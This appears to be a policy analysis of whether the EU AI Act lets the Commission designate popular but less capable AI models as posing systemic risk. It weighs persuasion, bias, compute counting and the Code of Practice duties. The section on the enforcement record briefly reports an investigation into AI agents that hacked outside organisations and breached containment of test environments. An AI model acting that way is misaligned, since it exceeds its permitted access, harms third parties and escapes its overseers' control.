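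The estimate of 100,000 is closer to an upper bound for accidental bias. Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to argue, chose a subject on which opinions are easy to change, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Their chatbot also argued against whatever each user believed, whereas a biased model pushes all its users the same way and can convert only those who disagree. If half of the 10 million already agree, the estimate falls to about 50,000. The estimate also assumes that the effect does not fade before people vote and that no rival model pushes them the other way.

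For a provider determined to influence its users, the estimate of 100,000 is closer to a lower bound. The chatbot was told to mention basic income at most once in a relevant session, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. A provider could also continue for years or promote many positions at once. The calculation excludes friends and relatives whom the users might persuade in turn. But bolder persuasion would be easier to detect. Even the restrained version made users rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending.

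We can estimate factual errors in a similar way, without assuming that anyone changes their mind. EBU and BBC cite a survey in which about 7% of people said they get news from AI assistants each week. If 7% of the 10 million users, or 700,000 people, each ask one news question a week, and 20% of the answers have a significant accuracy problem, they would receive 140,000 such answers a week. The true figure may be higher, because chatbot users are more likely than the general public to ask a chatbot for news, or lower, because assistants have improved since the audit. Not every reader believes or acts on a wrong answer.

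### When many organisations use one model

Adding up individual effects leaves out harms that arise because many organisations rely on the same model, a situation Hacker and colleagues call a monoculture. If a leading language model is biased and hundreds of products depend on it, the same bias can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

When many employers use the same model, its errors can shut the same person out of every job, which separate errors rarely do. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each using a different screening model that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject this applicant is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model in the same way and it always rejects the same people, the chance is 5%, or one in 20, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

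Real cases would lie between these extremes. Employers give models different instructions, which makes their errors less alike, but different models often learn from similar data, which makes their errors more alike even without a monoculture. Hacker and colleagues draw on *Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues on whether monoculture leads to such uniform outcomes. Their own account is conceptual and does not estimate how often such outcomes occur. Röttger and colleagues give no measurements for their claim that a culturally biased model could make societies more alike.

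It is unclear how capability affects this kind of harm. According to the research that Hacker and colleagues review, training on human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. A more accurate model would lower the 5% in the example, but it would not make the employers' errors more independent, because that depends on how many of them use the same model. For monoculture, the relevant form of reach is therefore a model's share of a particular activity, such as screening job applicants.

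### Google's objection

In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, its October 2023 paper for the negotiators, Google disputed that reach is a source of risk at all. It accepted that wider deployment might make harm from known risks more likely, but argued that the presence of harmful capabilities drives risk, "not scale alone".

Google mainly argued that the number of users does not indicate how they use a model. Millions of people might use one for trivial tasks with little effect on society, while a few decision-makers in a critical sector could cause large-scale harm with a model that hardly anyone else uses. Malicious users will look for a tool that suits them, whether or not it is popular. Google also objected that user numbers change, are known only after release, and are hard to count across other companies' products.

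Röttger and colleagues do not mention Google's paper, but their study answers several of its points. The monthly reports they propose from companies that offer a model would keep up with changing usage numbers and deal with much of the problem of other companies' products. Not knowing the numbers before release also matters little, because harms from wide use cannot occur until people use the model. Harms that arise from ordinary use require neither malicious users nor a model with unusual capability.

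The argument for designating models by reach does not adequately address how people use them. It assumes that nothing can be known about the content of conversations, and its definition of reach excludes use in critical settings. If 10 million people ask one model for political advice and another 10 million have a different model format spreadsheets, both models have the same reach. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this difference in use largely determines whether any persuasion occurs. Google was right that the number of users is poor evidence of harm without some knowledge of what they do with the model.

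The objection that scale only multiplies risk is less convincing, because under the Act's definition, anything that makes harm more likely increases risk. Google also conceded that capability is not the same as risk, and that less capable models might be more dangerous if people used them in sensitive areas. This concession is a reason to consider both the model and its use.

### Whether added-up harm is systemic

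Many small harms can be serious without being systemic. In finance, where the term became established, a systemic risk is one that threatens the financial system as a whole, as when the failure of one bank brings down others. Hacker and colleagues compare definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and derive four criteria:

- Scale. The harm affects a large part of a system.
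- Collective harm. The damage can exceed the sum of what individuals suffer, for instance because an institution stops working.
- Irreversibility. The harm lasts a long time and may be impossible to undo.
- Complexity. The parts of the system are so connected that a failure can spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

They also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise. At the single-model level, which is the closest to what the AI Act calls reach, many people or products depend on one model. At the other three, several models fail together, models are built into large platforms (as with Grok, which produced sexualised images on X), or models are built into institutions such as the police.

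By these criteria, the case for calling a harm systemic is much stronger for some effects of wide use than for others.

| | Shifts in political opinion | Errors in answers | Bias shared by many organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Met if millions discuss politics with the model | Met for a popular assistant | Met if most organisations in a field use the model |
| Collective harm | Only if the shifts change an outcome, such as an election | Possible if people lose trust in reliable sources | Yes, because people have nowhere else to turn |
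| Irreversibility | Low for opinions, which partly revert within weeks; high for an election result | Low for a single error; higher for lost trust | High for those who miss out on jobs or credit |
| Complexity | Little evidence | Some, as errors pass into other products and texts | Considerable, as one fault appears in many places at once |

Hacker and colleagues are more willing to call these harms systemic. They conclude that large-scale discrimination and hallucinations both generally qualify under their framework, although the word "specific" in the Act's definition makes hallucinations hard to include. When ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children, the harm to him was serious, but they do not consider such cases systemic if they remain exceptional. In their view, hallucinations become systemic when they damage the information a whole society relies on.

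No one has yet demonstrated that AI assistants' misrepresentation of news has harmed public debate or trust in the news. The EBU's press release on the audit, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), quotes its deputy director-general calling the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual". The audit supports that description insofar as it found the same problems in every country and language. But it cannot show those harms, because it examined the assistants' answers and not their consequences.

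The evidence on political opinion is weaker still. A hundred thousand changed votes could decide who governs if they all fell in one close national election, but if they were spread over 27 countries and many elections, they would meet the criterion of scale and perhaps no other. A regulator could not tell these cases apart by the total number of users.

Monoculture fits the criteria best, but a count of direct users would largely miss it. In the hiring example, the count would include the ten employers, among millions of other users, but not the applicant they reject. The number of business users, listed in point (f) of Annex XIII, comes closer to measuring businesses' dependence on the model, but it does not show what they use the model for or whether they have an alternative.

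## How would the Commission designate a widely used model below the frontier?

The Commission would have to designate a particular model, not the chatbot, phone or office program that uses it. It would need to know which model a popular product runs on, how capable that model is and how many people use it. Providers publish little about any of this.

### Candidate models

In late 2026, four kinds of model could be both popular and behind the frontier:

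- Small models behind free chatbots. A provider can save money by answering free users, or easy questions, with a smaller model. These may have more users than any other kind, but they are the hardest to document. OpenAI, for example, does not break down its figure for ChatGPT search by model.
- Models built into phones and office software. Apple announced in 2024 that its newer phones would run a language model with about 3 billion parameters. The European Commission estimates the training compute of such models as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model of this size would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Office assistants more often send requests to a larger model on a server.
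- Popular open-weight models. These are the best documented. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with about 7.5 × 10^23 operations. To set its marker for general-purpose models, the European Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, and the results ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. There are no reliable figures for how many people in the Union use such models.
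- Older flagships. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* names GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Mistral Large 2 as models above 10^25 operations that were then at or near the frontier. All three came out before August 2025, and better models have since overtaken them.

For an older flagship above 10^25 operations, reach matters only once its provider has rebutted the compute presumption.

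A designation may also take effect later for an older model. The European Commission's guidelines apply the grace period for models released before August 2025 to a model's entire lifecycle. If the Commission designated Llama 3.1 8B now, Meta could argue that it had until August 2027 to meet the extra duties. The Commission could reply that the same guidelines require a provider to comply from the moment it learns of the designation.

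### Small models trained by larger ones

Many small models get part of their ability through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of a larger "parent". If the parent's compute counted towards the small model's total, some small models would already exceed 10^25 operations, and the Commission would not need to consider their reach.

When the Commission consulted on its guidelines in 2025, it was unclear how it would designate a widely used model below the frontier. In its reply, *GPAI Consultation*, the German research-information institute FIZ Karlsruhe asked how far distillation counts and gave the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model intended for training smaller ones. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) had already discussed distillation as a way around compute thresholds in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*.

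In its final guidelines, the European Commission says that providers need not count the compute used to train the parent model. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) states instead that providers of a distilled model must take into account the operations used to create the original. The law firm was discussing the 10^23 marker for general-purpose models, but its reading contradicts the guidelines when applied to the 10^25 threshold.

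The cost of running the parent is a different matter. If a provider trains a model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the European Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate that data, including any data it discards. This can be a large amount. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a parent with 400 billion parameters that writes 15 trillion tokens would use

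2 × (4 × 10^11) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That alone would put a small model trained on the data above the threshold, even if the provider kept only a tenth of what the parent generated. If the parent generated only 1.5 trillion tokens, generating them would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the small model would probably stay below the threshold. The guidelines do not specifically mention distillation in which the parent only scores existing text, but their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

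The European Commission requires providers to include the compute behind any existing weights they reuse. The parent's training compute therefore also counts if the provider builds the small model from the parent's weights, for instance by removing parts of the parent and training what remains. Two equally capable small models could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one was built from the parent's weights and the other was trained only on the parent's answers.

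A provider's small models might legally be the same model as its flagship. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) emphasises that such work never creates a new model. On this view, a compressed version of a flagship with systemic risk is already in the systemic-risk class. But a small model with its own large pre-training run probably has its own lifecycle, even if a parent model helped to train it. Otherwise, there would be little reason to exclude the parent's training compute from the small model's total.

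Under the lifecycle rule, the Commission can also add up the users of several dated versions of a model if they come from the same pre-training run. A successor with a new pre-training run would be a new model, which the Commission would need to designate separately.

### Opening a case

A provider does not have to notify the Commission under Article 52(1) just because its model is widely used. The Commission currently recognises only two triggers, which are crossing 10^25 operations and substantially modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A provider that reaches 10,000 business users can therefore choose not to notify without risking a fine.

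The Commission must then find the model itself or wait for a qualified alert from the scientific panel. An alert can lead to designation only under Article 90(1)(a), which requires the panel to have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. A list of popular models would not be enough, because having many users is not in itself a concrete risk. The Commission does not have to meet this condition when it acts on its own initiative, but it must still justify the designation.

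Information may also come from others. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. A company that has built a product on a popular model may be the first to notice that many customers have encountered the same fault.

### Gathering the evidence

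The Commission's power to request information under Article 91 suits models that already have systemic-risk duties better than candidates for designation. Article 92 is similarly limited. It lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when requested information is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model the Commission is only considering for designation is not yet in that class.

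The European Commission says it has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, a year before it could demand information such as user numbers from the companies that offer them. This gap matters less for a popular model than for a secret one, because the AI Office can buy access to a chatbot or an API like any other customer, or download an open-weight model, and run its own tests. It would still have to get user numbers from the companies.

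Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers that breach their duties, withhold or misstate requested information, refuse access for an evaluation, or fail to carry out measures it has requested. It cannot fine a provider just because its model is popular. A provider whose model is designated because of its reach therefore risks a fine mainly through how it responds to the investigation and whether it complies afterwards. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

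Under the guidelines, the Commission will give a provider a draft of the decision, a chance to comment and access to the Commission's file before rejecting the provider's argument that its model presents no systemic risk. The guidelines base these steps on the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They do not include the same steps for designations, but the Charter right should apply there too, because a designation also imposes duties on a particular company.

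### Reassessment and court review

Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment under Article 52(5). The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The article does not set a deadline for the Commission's answer.

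This interval suits capability better than reach. A model's abilities change little unless its provider develops it further, and better models usually take time to far surpass it, but its user numbers can change in a week. The invented model from the discussion of counting had about 6.3 million users, 4 million of them through one company's app. Suppose the Commission designates it on 1 February and the app switches to a competitor's model on 1 March. The model loses almost two-thirds of its users, but its provider cannot ask for a reassessment until August. The Commission could end the designation earlier on its own initiative but would not have to.

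The reach presumption would still apply, because the provider would have lost only one registered business account. Even a provider whose customers had mostly stopped using the model might struggle to show new reasons if the Commission kept counting dormant accounts.

A provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the beginning can instead apply to the EU's General Court within two months to have it annulled, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The designation stays in force during the case unless the court orders interim relief, which usually requires urgency and serious, irreparable harm. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that EU judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent and supports its conclusions, even when the Commission has some discretion over complex economic assessments.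 A court would probably review a technical assessment of an AI model in much the same way. It would judge the designation on the facts at the time of the decision, so a later fall in user numbers would not help the provider's case.

### The seven criteria applied to one model

Suppose the invented model has 8 billion parameters and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text. Its training compute is about

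6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

or roughly one-fourteenth of the threshold. This is close to the published figure for Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose also that the model handles only text, can use simple tools, and scores well below the best models on benchmarks.

| Annex XIII criterion | The model | The Commission's argument | The provider's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 8 billion | Eight times the number that recital 98 associates with generality | Generality is not systemic risk |
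| (b) Training data | 15 trillion tokens | A large amount for a model of this size | Two much smaller models in the Commission's own guidelines used 36 trillion |
| (c) Compute | 7.2 × 10^23 operations | The figure may omit what the model learned from a larger one | One-fourteenth of the threshold |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text only | Little to argue | Leading models also handle images and sound |
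| (e) Capabilities | Well below the best; simple tool use | Businesses can adapt it and connect it to their own software | It cannot match the best models, especially when working unsupervised |
| (f) Market impact due to reach | 12,000 registered business accounts | The presumption applies | Only 7,000 accounts are active, and businesses could easily switch |
| (g) Registered end-users | 2 million on the provider's chatbot | Another 4 million people use the model through an app | The app's users are not registered with the provider |

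The Commission clearly has the better argument only on point (f). Point (g) helps it somewhat, although the roughly 6.3 million users under the broad count are only about 3% of the figure reported for ChatGPT search. Points (a) to (e) mostly favour the provider. The annex does not weight the criteria, so these five points do not rule out designation, but the Commission would need a strong explanation of why the model's reach makes up for them.

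Persuasion is probably the best risk for the Commission to cite, because larger models are more persuasive, whereas errors and stereotypes may be no worse in frontier models. Harmful manipulation is also one of the risks the Code of Practice lists.

The Commission would then have to compare total impact, meaning the number of users multiplied by the harm per user. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was about half as persuasive as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. If the invented model is about as persuasive as Llama 3.1 8B and harm is proportional to persuasive effect, its 6.3 million users would give it as much impact as a model like GPT-4o with about 3.2 million. But to match a model with 100 million users, it would have to be about 16 times as harmful per user, which is impossible for a risk that is greater in more advanced models.

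The case therefore depends heavily on which frontier model the Commission chooses for comparison. The Commission would prefer one with few users. The provider would respond that a little-used model is a poor measure of the impact the legislators had in mind, and could also object that these experiments do not measure the effect of ordinary conversations.

On these facts, the provider would probably win, so the Commission would be unwise to choose such a model for its first case about reach. An older flagship whose provider had recently rebutted the compute presumption would be a better candidate. Its parameter count, training data and compute would all support designation, and it might be close enough to the frontier for its reach to outweigh the gap in capability.

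### The opposite case: ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed published argument for using the designation power below the compute threshold. ESM3 is a specialised biology model that EvolutionaryScale built for designing proteins. A user enters a partial description of a protein, such as a stretch of amino acids, a three-dimensional shape or a biological function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an API with safety filters.

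Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning the agent into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that no measurements support them. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

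Qureshi and colleagues base their legal argument on points (d) and (e) of Annex XIII. Point (d) lists biological sequences as an example of what a model may take in or produce, and ESM3 is among the most capable models for designing proteins. They conclude that Article 51(1)(b) would allow the Commission to designate ESM3 even though its compute is below 10^25 operations. Their argument doesn't depend on the number of users, because their concern is the few people who might misuse the model.

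The main obstacle is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. ESM3 works with proteins, not human language, so it does not fit the Commission's rule of thumb for identifying them, and the guidelines exclude models built specifically for tasks such as predicting the weather. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "significant generality" broadly enough to include models that can do many different tasks within biology, and preferably to revise the guidelines as well. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model could be classified as having systemic risk without being general-purpose.

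ESM3's compute may be a further obstacle. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, which would put it well above the 10^23 marker for general-purpose models. But the Commission's formula gives a much lower figure for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 operations.

The published figure is probably for the 98-billion-parameter version. The downloadable version fails the language test, and it also falls below the compute marker unless EvolutionaryScale repeated the training data about 15 times.

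A popular chatbot model like the invented one is clearly general-purpose, but it may not present any risk specific to high-impact capabilities. ESM3 may present a serious risk that depends on unusual ability. However, it may not be general-purpose, and Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced *general-purpose* models. Designating ESM3 for its capabilities would show that a model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations can enter the class, but not that user numbers can make up for a lack of capability.

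### The enforcement record so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a designation under Article 52(4), and there is no public sign of a qualified alert. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information, but no list appears to have been published yet.

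The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have assessed their own models against the systemic-risk criteria.

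The best-known investigation so far concerns the behaviour of advanced models. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, but not whether a popular model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

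The scientific panel has been working on the same incidents. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, and the panel held a special meeting on 9 October and its second regular meeting on 23 November. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November) reports that the panel contributed questions to the requests sent to the two companies, which covered every case in which a model had breached containment and whether it had affected the EU.

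At the November meeting, the panel also discussed its first areas of work: evaluations, cyber risk, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The last is the closest to the harms of wide use. The European Commission invited members to propose further topics, so the panel could raise market reach as a topic, but the announcement does not mention user numbers.

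### Changing the criteria by delegated act

The Commission could make it easier to designate models for their reach by updating the Annex XIII criteria through a delegated act. It must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

The Commission could settle how to count business users, replace the figure of 10,000, or set a threshold for end-users in point (g). Its power to add a new criterion, such as a model's share of the market for screening job applicants, is less certain. It could present this criterion as a more precise version of point (f), but a provider might object that "updating" a list does not include adding to it.

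However, a delegated act cannot change the essential elements of a law, and this power extends only to the annex. The Commission could not use it to remove the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" from Article 3(65), or to add market reach as a third condition in Article 51(1). Even if it lowered the threshold number of business users, the Commission would have to decide on each model separately.

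The Commission might achieve more through Article 51(3), which lets it amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators. It recognises that such changes could create new triggers for notification. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, recital 111 allows thresholds for high-impact capabilities to take account of the number of users. The Commission might therefore combine compute and user numbers, for example by setting a threshold of 10^24 operations for models with more than 10 million users in the Union. A provider whose model exceeded both figures would have to notify the Commission, which would no longer need to find the model itself.

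A combined test would still have to identify models with high-impact capabilities, because that is the purpose of the thresholds. The Commission would need evidence that popular models trained with 10^24 operations often match the most advanced ones, perhaps because of better training methods. A threshold based only on user numbers would be much harder to defend, since they provide almost no evidence of what a model can do. To cover popular but plainly less capable models, the Commission would probably need Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

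## Would the duties that follow designation suit the risks of wide use?

Designating a popular model would do little for its users unless the resulting duties led its provider to find and reduce the harms of wide use. The experts who worked out those duties in detail had frontier models in mind, and only some of what they wrote suits a popular model with modest capabilities.

### Article 55 and the lost exemptions

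Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission says that evaluations must follow standardised protocols and use state-of-the-art tools, and that the risks to assess include those from the model's development, release or use.

Designation also ends three exemptions for providers of open-source models whose licence and published information meet certain conditions. These providers normally need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the Union if they are based elsewhere. Requiring documentation for companies matters most for the harms of wide use, because a company that knows a model's limitations can test its own product for them. Providers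 of closed models already have to supply this documentation, so designation would not change that duty for them.

Article 55 leaves the practical detail open. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies it in ten commitments on safety and security. Hacker and colleagues overstate the Code's status when they write that providers who follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity. By the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only harmonised standards create such a presumption, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026. Providers may also comply by other adequate means, so the provider of a popular model could propose its own measures against bias.

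### The four specified risks

Under the Code, a provider identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable and adds safeguards if it is not. Every provider must include four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, for instance because the model makes a weapon much easier to design or acquire.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
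- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It may be aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.

Only harmful manipulation has much to do with wide use, and its definition is narrower than it seems. A provider that secretly told its chatbot to argue against users' opinions, as researchers did in the field experiment on basic income, would come close to meeting it. The Code specifically mentions influence over several turns of conversation that people cannot reasonably detect. But an accidental political slant in a model is not a strategic distortion of beliefs, and stereotypes and factual errors are even further from the definition.

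### How bias could enter the assessment

Appendix 1.2 of the Code divides the characteristics of systemic risks into essential and contributing ones. The three essential ones restate Article 3(65): a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant market impact, and the potential of this impact to spread across the value chain. The Code applies the last condition to the impact, although the grammar of Article 3(65) leaves this open.

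One of the six contributing characteristics is that a risk is "reach-dependent", meaning that it increases with the model's reach. The other five describe risks that increase with capability, materialise quickly, set off further risks, are hard to reverse, or allow a few actors or events to do disproportionate damage. Reach can therefore strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, but it cannot replace the link to high-impact capabilities.

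Bias can still enter the assessment through Measure 2.1, which requires providers to look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones:

1. The provider lists risks that its model could present, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination and democratic processes, and risks from false content.
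2. It analyses the nature of these risks, using the essential and contributing characteristics, and their possible sources. The sources include discriminatory bias, a tendency to hallucinate, use of the model for unsuitable tasks, and its number of business users and end-users.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

The final Code keeps the third draft's wording on end-users, so people who use the model through another company's product still count.

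Suppose a popular model reinforces gender stereotypes in stories. This belongs on the provider's list as a risk to fundamental rights. In the second step, bias and the number of users both appear as sources of risk, and this risk depends on reach. But if frontier models produce the same stereotypes just as often, the provider can argue in the third step that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and remove it from the list.

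Hacker and colleagues think large-scale discrimination does meet the Act's definition. They argue that the most advanced models can discriminate on an unprecedented scale because they combine wider deployment, greater user trust and persistent subtle biases. This argument is less helpful for a model below the frontier. Wide deployment is not a capability, and if deployment is what makes bias dangerous, an equally popular weak model poses much the same danger.

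The AI Office could make it harder for providers to dismiss bias. Providers compiling their lists of risks must consider relevant information that the Office or the scientific panel has communicated to them. In its 2024 Q&A, the European Commission gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of a systemic risk. If the Commission designated a model and explained that it was concerned about bias, the provider could hardly leave bias off its list, although it could still argue that the definition excludes bias.

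### The duties applied to a popular model

The hypothetical model from the discussion of designation has 8 billion parameters and about 6.3 million users, 4 million of whom reach it through another company's app. Some of the duties would suit it better than others.

Model evaluation would help if the provider tested the right things. The Code requires tests of a model's "propensities" and effects as well as its capabilities, and asks providers to match the conditions in which people are expected to use the model. Adversarial testing, however, is a poor way to find bias. A tester who tries to make a model misbehave is looking for a rare, serious failure, whereas bias is a tendency across many ordinary answers. Suppose the model makes the engineer a woman in 48% of its stories when it should do so in 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of statistical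 significance, a tester would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 4,900 stories.

An automated test can generate that many cheaply, but a person trying to provoke the model would not notice the difference.

The modest model might also avoid outside scrutiny. The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the provider must know the reference model well, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks. The provider then does not need to use independent external evaluators or publish a summary of its risk report. This exemption makes sense for weapons or cyberattacks, since a weaker model is usually less useful to an attacker. It makes less sense for bias, because a model with low scores may have a thousand times as many users as the reference model. The Code excludes a model from the lighter rules if its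 provider foresees materially different risk scenarios or has other reasons to think the risk has increased. A large difference in reach might be such a reason, but the Code does not specify this.

Risk assessment and mitigation would be the most useful duty. For most risks, providers must define levels of danger by the model's capabilities, which hardly works for a bias that is just as common in weak models. But for risks other than the four specified ones, the Code allows other criteria when such levels are unsuitable. For example, a provider could set a limit on how often answers differ by gender. The Code also suggests safeguards. Filtering the training data and adjusting the model's behaviour could reduce bias, but restricting access to vetted users would be impractical for a popular chatbot.

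The Model Report, which the provider must give the AI Office, could also expose a deliberate slant. It describes how people use the model, the principles the model should follow, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). A material change in how people use the model, or in the products that contain it, is a reason to update the report, so rapid growth could lead to a new assessment. The Code's definition of a model also includes its widely used versions, so a provider cannot assess only the most advanced one.

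Monitoring after release is the weakest of the duties for these harms. Providers must gather information about a model's behaviour and effects, and the Code suggests methods such as user feedback, reporting channels, outside research and privacy-preserving logs. It does not specifically require them to measure bias in real conversations, survey users over time or count users. They must monitor the model in their own products but not in other companies' products. The provider of the invented model could therefore comply without learning much about the 4 million people who use the app. Monitoring is also meant to check whether systemic risks remain acceptable, so a provider that has dismissed bias as non-systemic has little reason to look for it.

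Incident reporting suits sudden harms. A provider must report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. For serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the deadline is 15 days. If a recruitment product built on the model unlawfully rejected women, the 15-day deadline could apply. But the provider might never learn of the discrimination, because each applicant sees only her own rejection. Gradual changes in opinion would not trigger a report, and neither would most wrong answers about the news, however many there were.

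The cybersecurity duty would probably add nothing under the Code, which exempts any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The invented model resembles Llama 3.1 8B, and much stronger open-weight models are available, so its provider would have no security commitment. The exemption also removes the Code's safeguards against tampering, which may be the more important security risk for a popular model. Stealing such a model would be pointless, but an attacker who secretly altered it could influence millions of people. Article 55 itself contains no such exemption, so the AI Office could still question whether the provider had done enough.

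### Two assessments of the fit

Röttger and colleagues asked whether the duties would "meaningfully address" risks from reach, and concluded that most are general enough to apply to these risks as effectively as to any other. Red-teaming (adversarial testing) and protection of model weights mainly concern frontier risks, but a provider's reports could cover bias as well as dangerous capabilities. They also noted that risks from reach were clearly not a major emphasis.

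The third draft of the Code listed risks to non-discrimination and democratic processes only for "potential consideration". The final Code is somewhat firmer, since providers "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their lists of risks. Its four specified risks still focus on advanced capabilities, as the drafters of the third version said they intended.

Hacker and colleagues criticise the final Code for a "fundamental rights gap". The Code mentions fundamental rights among the types and sources of risk, but they are almost absent from its four specified risks. Hacker and colleagues describe this as a compromise between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who gave equal weight to harms that already affect many people. They accept that providers and the AI Office could use Measure 2.1 to bring discrimination and hallucinations back in, but doubt whether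 they will.

Röttger and colleagues show that a provider could use the duties to deal with bias if it wanted to, but Hacker and colleagues explain why it might not have to. The second point matters more for designation, which is meant to make providers do what they would not do voluntarily.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter did not intend it for popular models in general. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because they consider the link to the most advanced capabilities central to systemic risk. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page also describes the chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

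### Three cautions

Röttger and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about using reach, without deciding how much weight each deserves. The first is that a criterion based only on reach would extend the duties to more providers and could distract from what some consider the most serious risks. The number of added providers depends on the threshold. Their own proposal would capture only models with millions of users, and some of those models' providers presumably have systemic-risk models already. A threshold of 10,000 business accounts could bring in many more. The compute threshold may dilute the focus even without a reach criterion, since the Code's chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years.

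The second caution is that rules about bias and discrimination may be more contentious in jurisdictions that regard these as social or political matters rather than technical safety problems. But rules on frontier risks are contentious too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax" and that Washington opposes international regulation. A more serious difficulty is that someone must decide which answers are politically neutral, and a public authority that did so could threaten free debate. The AI Office could reduce this danger by requiring providers to test for political slant and disclose the results, without prescribing how the model should answer.

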